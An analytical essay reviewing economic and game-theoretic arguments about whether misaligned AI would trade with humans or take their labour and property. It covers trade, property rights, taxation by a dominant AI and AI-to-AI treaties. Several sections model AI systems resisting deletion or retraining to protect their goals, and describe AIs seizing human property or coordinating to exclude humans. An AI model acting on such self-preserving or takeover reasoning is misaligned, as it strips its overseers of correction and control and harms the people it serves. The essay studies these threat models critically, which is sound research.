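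Grace argues that the trade doesn't happen because nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them the sugar. Even telling them that they would be left alone if they moved out of the kitchen would help both sides. AI systems can talk to humans, so they would not face this obstacle. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin see Restrepo's model as a formal version of the same hope, since even a vastly superior party has to choose how to use its time.

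Grace shows that a large difference in strength does not by itself rule out trade. Her analogy with ants gives less reason to think that humans would be useful to AI. Ants can get into places that people can't, whereas an advanced AI could presumably build a machine to do anything a human body can do. She accepts that humans may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans if humans could talk to them.

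Even if people and AI can communicate, Newman argues, AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, let alone find that person and agree on a price. Most jobs also use up something valuable, such as materials or a patient's one chance at an operation, and an employer won't hand these to a worker who wastes more of them, however low the wage. People take years to retrain, and the jobs where they have a comparative advantage might not last that long.

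In the worked example, ten hours of human work saved one hour of computing. If the AI has to spend six minutes of computing on instructing the worker and checking her results, the saving shrinks by a tenth and the most she can earn falls from $100 an hour to $90. If the AI is instead 10,000 times faster than she is, her ten hours save only 3.6 seconds of computing, and if supervising her takes four seconds, nobody will hire her at any wage. A higher value of computing wouldn't change this, because it would raise the cost of supervision and the value of her work in the same proportion.

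### Where the trade argument needs a small gap

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds however large the productivity gap is, and high wages depend more on computing being scarce than on the gap being small. But the gap does affect whether trade is worth the transaction costs. Each hour of human work saves less of the AI's time as the gap grows, so trade lasts only if supervision costs fall just as quickly. They may, since other people or a small, cheap AI could do the checking. Some bargains, such as Grace's request to move out of the way, need hardly any checking. But optimists have to argue that supervision costs will stay low enough, because comparative advantage assumes low transaction costs.

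The assumption about force is harder to defend, and high human wages don't help. Restrepo notes that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large one makes both goods and its own costs set the price. If Freedonia were vast, hot dogs would trade at 2.25 buns and Sylvania would receive the whole gain from trade. Humans would be in Sylvania's position next to a vast AI economy. At $100 an hour, the employer in the worked example saves nothing by hiring a person instead of using AI. The wage that is best for humans therefore leaves the AI side with almost nothing to lose if trade ends, while the land and energy that humans hold could still be worth taking. Something other than the gains from trade would have to deter theft, and whether anything can do so depends on the size of the gap in force, not in production.

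## Repeated dealings: when trade or restraint pays better than theft

A far more capable AI may gain too little from a single trade with humans to deter it from theft, but by stealing it also gives up all the trades that would have followed. Two recent papers build on this to argue that even a misaligned AI could have selfish reasons not to take everything humans own. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider AI roughly a match for humans, and they think trade could keep the peace. The economist Henry Thompson considers AI that no human government could punish, and relies mostly on the grimmer idea that a thief who means to come back has a reason to leave the victims something.

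### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that AI systems are legally property. A company may delete or retrain a system at any time, and it has good reason to do so if it can replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. Deletion or retraining would stop the system from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them as well as the company. The company benefits from shutting the system down, but everyone shares the risk that it will fight back.

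Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides would aim for permanent victory, because an enemy that recovers can retaliate.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
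|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

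Nobody has measured these payoffs, and only their order matters. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500 to the attacker, neither side would want to attack a peaceful neighbour, and each would need only reassurance that the other would not attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so a remedy that works there should also work in the other games.

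Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A more obvious remedy is a law against deleting or retraining AI systems without good reason. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this law changes what the AI gets if it obeys. Humans still make it work for them almost all the time, but they have to treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, which leaves 3,500 for humans. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so both sides keep the peace.

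But it holds only for some payoffs. Suppose a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AI rebelling, humans would have to give it at least 1,000, leaving themselves at most 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, but then the AI would attack to get 3,999 rather than 3,000, so no division works. Even when a division does work, humans are safe only while they exploit the AI. A kinder generation that left it alone would give it a chance to attack. The AI also has little reason to trust the law to last, since whatever the law gives it comes out of what humans could have had.

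### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongs them, as companies already can. Contracts solve a prisoner's dilemma in everyday commerce. Suppose an honest sale is worth 3 to each side, while a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. The seller has a similar chance to cheat, so without courts neither trusts the other, no sale takes place, and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, the cheater gets only 2, and both prefer the honest sale.

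A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because no court would be left after a breach. They could still sign enforceable contracts for ordinary things, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine, because the court would still exist if someone broke one. Each trade also creates value, whereas a ban on deleting AIs only moves value from one side to the other.

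The other two rights protect what the AI earns. If the AI could not own property, its owner could confiscate its earnings, and if it could not sue, anyone could extort them by threatening to wreck its computers. Salib and Goldstein would not give the AI a right to improve itself, copy itself without limit or have comprehensive privacy, since these could shift power suddenly or hide how strong the AI had become.

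If each trade is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5,000, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would choose to keep trading.

This figure is misleading because the model gives a side that attacks a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. The attacker in effect forfeits its earnings, whereas a real AI would presumably keep the computers it had bought. In a smaller version of the game, in the article's appendix, this assumption changes the AI's choice. The game has three rounds, and honest trade earns each side 4 per round, or 12 altogether, while a successful attack leaves the attacker with 10 in total. After two rounds, an AI that has earned 8 therefore prefers to trade once more and finish with 12. If it could keep the 8 and add the 10, it would have 18, so it would attack.

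If the AI would keep its past earnings after attacking, only the prospect of future trade can deter it. It must always expect at least 1,667 more trades, assuming it values later trades as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting later trades would generally just increase the number required. But if the AI values each trade at 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only as much to it as 1,000 trades at full value, which is too few. To be deterred, it would have to value each trade at 99.94% or more of the one before. This condition is easier to meet if trade is frequent. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a trade a year from now at about 80% of a trade today.

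Trade also fails to prevent conflict if both sides can foresee its end. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, Filan asked what would happen if everyone expected AI to become far stronger than humans and take what they had. Salib accepted that a predictable end to useful trade would cause conflict now. On the last day, neither side has any future trade to lose, so both attack. Knowing this, each would rather attack the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

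Salib thinks this doesn't happen when the end is distant or uncertain. He points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but finds it cheaper to trade for Guatemalan coffee. American voters and allies may also restrain it. Salib added that it must at least not be obvious that trade will run out, and Filan asked whether people should then avoid investigating whether it will. Salib's better answer was that years of peaceful trade would give humans time to influence what came later, for instance through laws that slow the growth of AI capabilities.

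Peace also requires trust. An AI that expects humans to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome even after humans grant the rights. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunting together yields the most, but only if everyone cooperates. Their payoffs imply that the AI needs less trust as the value of future trade rises. If future trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it must be 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. At 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, it need only be 50% sure, and at 10,000, 17%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still control AI systems without them. Humans would then be giving something up, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

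Some evidence that trade prevents violence comes from Indian cities, where a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In an experiment in Israel, people who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies support the general idea, but all the groups were human, so the studies don't show whether it holds across a wide capability gap.

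Companies might also refuse to build an AI that could turn down the work they gave it. Salib suggested in the interview that such an AI could owe its maker perhaps 15 or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a large but capped return.

### How strong the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein propose this remedy only for AIs in a middle range of capability, which they consider very wide and centred on roughly human ability. They exclude systems that humans can reliably control, and also systems so strong that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. With the strongest systems, they write, "We are dead either way," because rights would make no difference.

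They argue that AI could become much more capable than humans and still be within this range. To lose nothing by going to war, it would need cheap weapons that defeated people without damaging anything valuable, and that worked before people could destroy the valuable things themselves. They suggest that humans could deliberately make war more damaging to AI, for example with an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over. This would hurt AI much more than it hurt people. This kind of deterrence depends on the gap in force, and it can work even when the gap in reasoning is very large.

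Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on humans having something to sell. An AI could buy land or minerals from people, but only until it had what it wanted. After that, only human labour could keep trade going, perhaps through comparative advantage, and they accept that their proposal fails if that labour loses its value to AI. This could happen if AI were short of energy, which people also need to live.

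The proposal could make things worse if an AI used its legal earnings to become powerful enough that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. They think these duties would be enforceable because an AI with property has something to lose, but that is true only while humans can take the property away.

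### Punishment and exit

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further into the range that Salib and Goldstein leave out. He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He begins with humans who can punish theft, then takes away their advantages one at a time.

If humans can punish the AI and it expects them to do so, it buys zinc rather than stealing it. Suppose humans would lose 50 from a theft and 30 from punishing the AI. They would punish it, so it pays for the zinc. If they would lose only 20 from the theft, they wouldn't punish it, so it steals. An AI could therefore get away with many small thefts even when humans were strong enough to stop it. But Thompson's game has only one round, and real governments also punish small thefts to deter later ones. Of his four cases, only this one requires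 humans to be able to overpower the AI or at least hurt it.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong rivals control other territories. If the local AI takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less. A sufficiently patient AI will therefore take only part of what people have, so that they stay. It no longer pays for anything, because it always gains more by taking, but Thompson argues that competition limits how much it takes.

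Moving away protects only what people can take with them, such as their skills and some of their machines, but not farmland or ore. An AI that mainly wanted the land would lose little if the people living there left, and might prefer that they did. Moving also requires another AI that is willing to take people in and treat them better, which Thompson assumes. AI systems would not compete for people this way if they acted as a single bloc.

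### When taxing beats stealing

Thompson next considers a case in which one AI dominates and has no rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. He relies on an argument that the economist Mancur Olson made in 1993 about human rulers. A bandit who passes through a village once takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to someone else. A bandit who controls the village and expects to keep it does better by taking part of every harvest, because people who expect to lose everything stop planting. He may also pay for things that make the harvest larger, such as protection from other bandits. Olson called this an encompassing interest, meaning that the ruler's income depends on how productive his subjects are.

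Thompson's AI can tax people every year or take everything now. Let T be the yearly tax, S the one-time loot, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, once people have lost their reason to produce. Let d be its patience, measured as the value today, to the AI, of one unit received next year. An AI with d = 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 today.

Taxing forever is worth

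T + dT + d²T + ... = T / (1 − d)

Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or

S + ds / (1 − d)

The AI does at least as well by taxing if T / (1 − d) is at least S + ds / (1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side of the condition is the difference between the one-time loot and the smaller yearly take that follows, multiplied by the AI's patience. The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals takes a part or everything.

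| One-time loot (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly take after theft (s) | Patience needed (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | no level is enough |

In the first row, S − T is 60 and S − s is 90, so the AI's patience must be at least 60/90, or 0.67. This threshold stays the same in the second row, where the loot, the tax and the later takings all shrink by the same proportion. The AI needs more patience when human output loses value but human property does not. In the third row, people's work yields a tax of only 5 while their land and energy are still worth taking, so the threshold rises to 95/99, or 0.96.

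Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because a digital system can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But patience in his formula also depends on what the AI could earn by investing the loot. Suppose its resources could grow by 18% a year, the rate of economic growth in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation. Even if it cared about the distant future as much as the present, 85 units today would be worth as much to it as 100 next year, so d would be 0.85. That is high enough for the first row but not for the third. Loot of 100 invested at 18% earns 18 a year, much less than a tax of 40 but much more than a tax of 5.

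The last row is the most serious problem for Thompson's argument. He assumes that after a theft the AI would take in less each year than it would have from taxes, because people would stop producing. But an AI with capable robots could farm the land or mine the ore itself. If this brought in 6 a year and taxing people brought in 5, the AI would gain from theft immediately and in every later year, and a more patient AI would find theft even more attractive. Thompson answers in a footnote that comparative advantage would keep human work worth having. His ruler's restraint therefore depends on comparative advantage, as Salib and Goldstein's trade does.

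Humans would not do well under this ruler even if the argument worked. The AI in this case never trades, and takes as much as it can without discouraging work. Thompson accepts that it might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education whenever these increased output. His model treats humanity as a single producer, but a real AI could deal with people separately. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to feed someone who will never produce more than they eat.

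Some researchers propose building AI systems that care only about the near future, because such systems should have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that if one became powerful anyway, it would plunder instead of taxing. He is right about that danger, but his model begins with an AI that is already dominant, so it can't show whether short-sighted systems would be less likely to become dominant.

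### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. This might happen if many AI systems had insecure claims to the same people, so that another would take whatever one left. Rival AIs therefore protect people only if each securely controls its own territory.

Thompson borrows his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If people produce a large surplus of zinc, the AI steals it. So they produce only what they need to live on, which isn't worth the effort of stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first, and people then produce the zinc to settle the debt. They have a reason to deliver, because the AI can seize what little they have if they don't. The plan doesn't require all of humanity to act together, since anyone who produces a surplus will lose it.

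The AI pays in advance only if zinc delivered later is worth more to it than whatever else it could do in the meantime. If the zinc is worth 50 and the AI's best alternative is worth 40, the AI must be patient enough to value a payoff at the time of delivery at least 80% as much as an immediate one. A more capable AI that could make 60 by working on something else would never pay, however patient it was. In Thompson's model, it would then ignore people, who would live at subsistence, much worse off than before AI.

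Thompson argues that nobody can steal what does not yet exist. This is true of next year's zinc production, but the ore already exists and can be stolen, as can the farmland and rivers that people need to survive. If the AI has its own machines, a mine's owner can't make the mine worthless to it by refusing to work there. His game also leaves out forced labour.

### Three conditions for catastrophe

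Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is short-sighted. But in his own model, the effect of being able to escape depends on how patient the AI is. An AI that is impatient enough will take everything even if people can leave afterwards. Leaving then helps them only if the next AI takes less.

The AI also doesn't have to be short-sighted in any ordinary sense. With loot of 100, a yearly tax of 5 and a later take of 1, an AI that values next year at 95% of this year will steal. If it can use the land better than people can, it will steal however patient it is. But payment in advance might let people avoid total theft even if all three of his conditions held. So the three conditions don't guarantee catastrophe, which can also happen when some of them aren't met.

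He does establish the more limited claim that great power and indifference to humans are not enough to make an AI take everything. An AI far stronger than any government could still gain by leaving people some of their property, as long as their future work was worth more to it than what it could make from that property. This restraint can end if the AI becomes so much more productive than people that their work is worth little to it, while their land stays as valuable as before.

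### Paying an AI to limit its damage

Thompson also considers an AI that would have little reason to steal because it can supply itself and has no interest in what humans own. Its factories might still poison the air or overheat the rivers. He suggests that humans could pay the AI to do less damage if both sides could define and enforce the terms cheaply. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often settle such harms by bargaining. Thompson adds that the worse the damage, the more reason humans have to find a way to pay.

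When an AI does more damage, humans have more reason to pay it to stop, but they don't have more to pay with. Suppose cooling its waste water would cost the AI 10 a year and save crops worth 1,000 to humans. They would gladly pay 20, but an AI that supplies itself may not want anything they have. If they own something it does want, such as a lithium deposit, it could take the deposit rather than trade for it. They would need to offer something it wants but can't seize, such as future work, and provide it in instalments for as long as the water stayed cool. This could work even if the AI were far more powerful, because humans could enforce the deal by stopping the instalments. But the AI would have to value their work at more than 10 a year, even though we have assumed it can manage without it.

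## Property when human labour is no longer needed

The trade that Salib and Goldstein describe protects humans only while AI systems want human labour, and Thompson's self-interested ruler spares humans only while their labour is worth more than what they own. Robin Hanson and the writer Guive Assadi go further and argue that AI systems would respect human property even if humans produced nothing and could not defend themselves, because AI systems would need secure property in their dealings with one another. If they are right, humans do not need to be close to AI in ability or strength to keep their property.

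### Humans as retirees

Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) begins with people who have to leave their country and choose a new one. In his view, they would want a place that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence down. He doubts that they would look for a country full of short, stupid and sickly people, or study surveys of its citizens' beliefs. People choosing where to retire would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about theft.

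Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will live as retirees do, on what they own. The economy would be so rich that even a small income would buy a comfortable life. The robots' values would matter little, as long as the law that kept the peace among robots also covered humans.

Hanson was responding to a workshop of about two dozen experts, most of whom thought it very important to give future robots the right values. He later adds, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that similar values can even be a disadvantage. Rich neighbours who share your love of sea views will outbid you for a house on the coast, so you are better off if they prefer mountains. Katja Grace replies, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, that trading with the world economy is worth far less than having one whose main aim is to please you. She is right that shared values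 would be better, but Hanson's argument only requires that law be good enough.

Hanson explains why robots would keep to the law in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He quotes his own 1994 essay, which asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. One reason is that they would wonder who came next, perhaps the blond people, and another is that some of their best friends are tall. A majority could also rob retirees or the idle rich, but organising the first robbery would take a lot of effort, and it would make later ones easier, so everyone would have more to fear. Groups that live among everyone else are especially hard to rob, because they hear about the plan early and can suggest a different victim. For this to apply to robots, Hanson says, they must be well integrated into human society and become powerful gradually and peacefully.

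Retirees are a poor test of Hanson's argument. Most people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and retired people vote. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace points out that retirees may therefore be safe because of sympathy rather than law. She suggests looking instead at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks even they usually fare better than they would without law, but says she hasn't researched this extensively. An AI will never become an old human, so Hanson needs another reason why it would see harm to humans as a threat to itself.

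### The fear of being next

Assadi tries to supply that reason in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he published at the end of 2025. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His argument has four steps:

1. Secure property lets a large number of strangers plan around one another, and gives owners a reason to work and invest.
2. If a coalition takes everything from one group of owners, other owners fear that they will be next, so they work and invest less.
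3. AI systems that own property and trade with one another would lose from this, both because their own property would be less safe and because there would be less to buy.
4. Therefore they have a reason to leave human property alone, even if taking it would be easy and humans produce nothing.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. He denies that it requires affection, shared values, a balance of force or even trade. He also doesn't think it comes from human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share his kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who refuses. If property depends on the logic of large economies rather than on human nature, AI systems without human instincts could adopt it too.

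The argument works only if AI systems have something to lose. Assadi would let them earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own whatever a person can own, once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have similar rights, but they assume that AI will want to buy human labour, whereas Assadi allows for humans who live entirely on rents, dividends and interest.

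Assadi also expects property rights for AIs to make companies work harder on alignment, since only an AI that wanted to pay its makers would be worth building. Daniel Filan questioned this in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He said that if a company could make an AI hand over its wages, it could presumably make the AI do whatever else people wanted, and nobody would need property rights for protection. Assadi answered that the first AIs may well be easy to align, but that values will drift as companies build and copy later versions, and property rights are meant to protect humans after that happens.

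Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide up the property, and Alaska could not win a war against them. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the other states refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

His historical evidence comes from Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called war communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

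Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the policy cannot explain all of this. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas humans in Assadi's future produce nothing. Farmers who expect to lose their harvest plant less, but taking these humans' property would damage the economy only if it frightened the AIs that do the work.

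Suppose humans own 2% of everything and AIs own the other 98%. If the AIs took the human share and divided it in proportion to what each already had, an AI with 98 units would end up with 100. But if the theft also raised its chance of later losing everything by more than 2 percentage points, it would do better to leave humans alone. In general, this risk would deter AIs only if they thought theft increased it by more than the share of property that humans own.

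This result doesn't depend on how capable or strong humans are. It also implies that AI has less to gain from theft as humans become poorer relative to it. If humans owned 90% of all property, an AI with 10 units could end up with 100 through theft, and would gain on average even if it then had an 80% chance of losing it all. So humans are in most danger if AIs become able to seize property while humans still own most of it.

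Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Dos Capital* that if AIs can own property, they will end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human claims. Assadi also expects AIs to own most things, but by his argument this would make humans safer, because robbing them would bring in less. Mowshowitz predicts that if human wealth did not shrink quickly enough, AIs would agree to take it while still respecting one another's property. The calculation supports his view that AIs would have a motive to do this. Whether they would act on it depends on how much robbing humans would endanger their own property.

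Assadi recognises that some new rule might let AIs rob humans without that danger. He considers three such rules, under which property rights belong only to a single superintelligent AI, only to those with superhuman skill at coordination, or only to AIs.

### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan proposed another rule, under which only those who still do useful work keep their property. Humans would lose theirs, but working AIs would have no reason to feel threatened.

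Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI that all have jobs, ranked from A, the least capable, to C, the most capable. If AIs rob humans for being useless, the A AIs can foresee that progress will one day make them useless too, while they still own what they earned. A rule that takes everything from those who no longer work would therefore be bad for the A AIs, as it would for anyone who plans to stop working.

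This reply assumes that AIs will outlive their usefulness. Assadi considered whether constant upgrades might keep them useful, and asked why people could not then upgrade humans too. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but brains did not evolve to be.

An ageing AI might also have no wish to protect its retirement. A paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, so it could spend its savings on a newer AI with the same goal. It would have to be confident that the newer AI really had that goal, so it would face an alignment problem of its own. If it could solve that problem, becoming obsolete would not make it poorer, and it would have no stake in protecting owners who are no longer useful.

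The most capable AIs are the hardest case for Assadi, since they may never become obsolete. Filan imagined them doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing 40% and humans doing none. Assadi replied that the best AIs would still worry about a general strike. If the weaker AIs feared for their own property, they would demand more pay or stop working, and the best AIs could lose more than they gained by taking human property.

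Filan pointed out that stronger AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors have never had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres first. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work, in which case the victors would just have to build replacements. Filan considered it an open question how hard computers would be to destroy once they were valuable enough to protect.

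By this point in the exchange, humans depend for protection on the weaker AIs, which can withhold their work and destroy what the stronger AIs want. But the weaker AIs would use this leverage for their own sake, and might accept a guarantee that covered only AIs. Assadi therefore also has to explain why such a guarantee would be hard to give or to believe.

### Drawing the line around AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that AIs could take what humans own and still trust one another completely. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to a man collecting eggs from the hens in his barn. Neighbours who see him aren't alarmed and don't conclude that he is a thief.

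A defender of Assadi could answer that the hens never legally owned their eggs, while Assadi's argument is about owners who already have legal title. If the man took eggs from another farmer's barn, his neighbours would worry. Humans and AIs would hold land, shares and bank balances under the same law, so an AI that ignored the human entries in a register would damage a register that AIs also used. The hen analogy is therefore weaker than it first appears. But legal title does not by itself determine whether AIs would see the taking of human property as a threat to their own.

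Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that legally belongs mostly to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options, and the law requires people to obey those decisions and to use the mice's property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, but they don't try to predict how or when the arrangement would end.

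Unlike human owners, the mice don't know they own anything and cannot complain, sell or hire a lawyer. The city would also be unstable because the weakest party owns almost everything, and humans could be in the same position. By the earlier calculation, a large human share gives AIs a strong motive to rewrite the rules. So the mouse city is a better argument against expecting humans to keep most of the world's wealth than against expecting them to keep a little.

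AIs might also obtain human property without breaking any rule. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an advanced AI could find a way to get people to sign everything away in a legally binding way. Swindlers already take retirees' savings in countries where property is secure. To guard against this, people would need advisers able to recognise a superhuman negotiator's tricks, probably other AIs that are reliably on the humans' side. Hanson's retirees might therefore need some AIs to be aligned, even if most did not have to be.

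Humans are in more danger if AIs rob owners for being human than if they rob owners for being useless. An AI could become useless itself, so it would have reason to worry if useless owners were robbed. If AIs robbed humans for being human, even the weakest AI could reasonably think it would never be next.

Grace explains why an obvious line between two groups weakens the two things that normally keep a majority from robbing a minority. The first is the risk of punishment, which conspirators face because they have to recruit others before they know who will join and who will report them. If society has one clear division, everyone can guess which side the others will take, so nobody has to ask. The second is the fear that one robbery will lead to another, but a clear line makes the first robbery look like a special case. Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among many kinds of robots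 and mixtures of human and robot, all living under the same law. Hanson also warns against imposing heavy special taxes on artificial minds or treating them as property.

This advice conflicts with some other safety measures. The special duties that Salib and Goldstein would impose on AIs might prevent a sudden shift in power, but they would also mark AIs as a separate class.

Assadi doubts that "AIs versus humans" would be the natural division. He expects many mixed groups of humans and AIs, and doesn't find today's models culturally alien. He thinks people could create the division themselves by denying AIs rights. In 1804, after Haiti's slaves had overthrown their masters, the country's new ruler ordered all the French there killed.

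He also mentions Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller had wrongly expected the persecution to stay within limits. Other limits have lasted much longer. In the slave-owning societies that Hart described, owners could rely on property law for generations while the law treated other people as goods. Assadi finds that total seizure was rare and often irrational in European conquest, which raises the same question about where the stronger side stops.

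Filan pointed out that humans who expect AI to surpass them also have a reason to establish that the strong should not kill the weak, because they could be next, yet they still eat pigs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about future AI, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He also argued that animals do not spare one another, so humans break no shared rule by killing them. On the first point, Filan's impression was that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. This is weak evidence, because one person's diet does little to change how AIs will behave, but it suggests that expecting stronger successors is not enough to make someone protect weaker beings.

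### Agreements that leave humans out

People judge a business partner's honesty mainly from past behaviour, since they can't look inside anyone's head. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for plans to steal, or redesign themselves to make such checks easy. Two AIs could also build a third one together and trust it to represent them both. Humans could not take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. An AI could therefore rob humans and still prove to other AIs that it would never rob them.

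Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties have trouble reaching agreements. They may hide their capabilities because revealing them would weaken their position, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal later. He doesn't expect AIs to escape these problems by showing one another their code, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He considers a jointly built "treaty bot" the most intriguing proposal, but one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it.

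If treaty bots fail mainly when one side cannot understand them, they could work well among advanced AIs but be useless to humans. This weakness supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as much as Assadi's.

AIs may also be able to trust one another without reading each other's minds. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software copies of human brains. Someone could save one version, test its loyalty in staged situations and then make any number of copies. If every copy agreed to be deleted and replaced after a short time, none would live long enough for its values to change, so the copies could cooperate without any law.

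Shulman also described how two groups that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies of its own members to joint inspection teams, which could look anywhere but could send only short, public messages. The groups would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not bring secrets back. This avoids part of Assadi's objection about opaque networks, because each group relies on tested copies of its own members rather than on interpreting the other group's networks.

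Hanson answers in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade would bring most of these benefits more efficiently. That may be true of ordinary business, but AIs that already had reliable treaties could use them to agree on a single large theft and then return to ordinary property law among themselves.

Assadi is probably right that coordination problems won't disappear entirely. But AIs could rob humans without solving all of those problems. They would only need to trust each other enough to agree on one exception to the property rules and to believe that there would be no others.

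Assadi has a separate answer to the worry that AIs will be much better than humans at coordination, though not perfect. A man who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software, and might not learn to in ten years, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi concludes that people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, as long as both parties started in the same system of property. Filan thought this showed that few differences in coordination ability are large enough to shut the weaker party out, though some might be.

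The example also supports Assadi less than it seems to. Amazon would gain almost nothing from taking the ice cream seller's cart, and the state, which is stronger than Amazon, would punish it for the theft. The example therefore shows that a wide gap in sophistication is harmless when someone stronger than both parties enforces the law. In Assadi's future, other AIs would have to enforce it.

Having many AIs makes a conspiracy harder to organise, but it also means that more AIs could be the first to steal. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that property rights were hard to restore once broken. If the AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would seize property would be 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system, in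 which case a single theft would not necessarily start a chain reaction.

### One AI ahead of all the others

An AI stronger than everyone else combined has no reason to care whether others trust it. Grace and Assadi both accept this, so their argument requires something close to parity among the AIs, though not between humans and AIs. The argument allows for powerless humans as long as no AI, or small group of AIs, can ignore the rest. Grace adds that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined would find it easier to organise a takeover than millions would.

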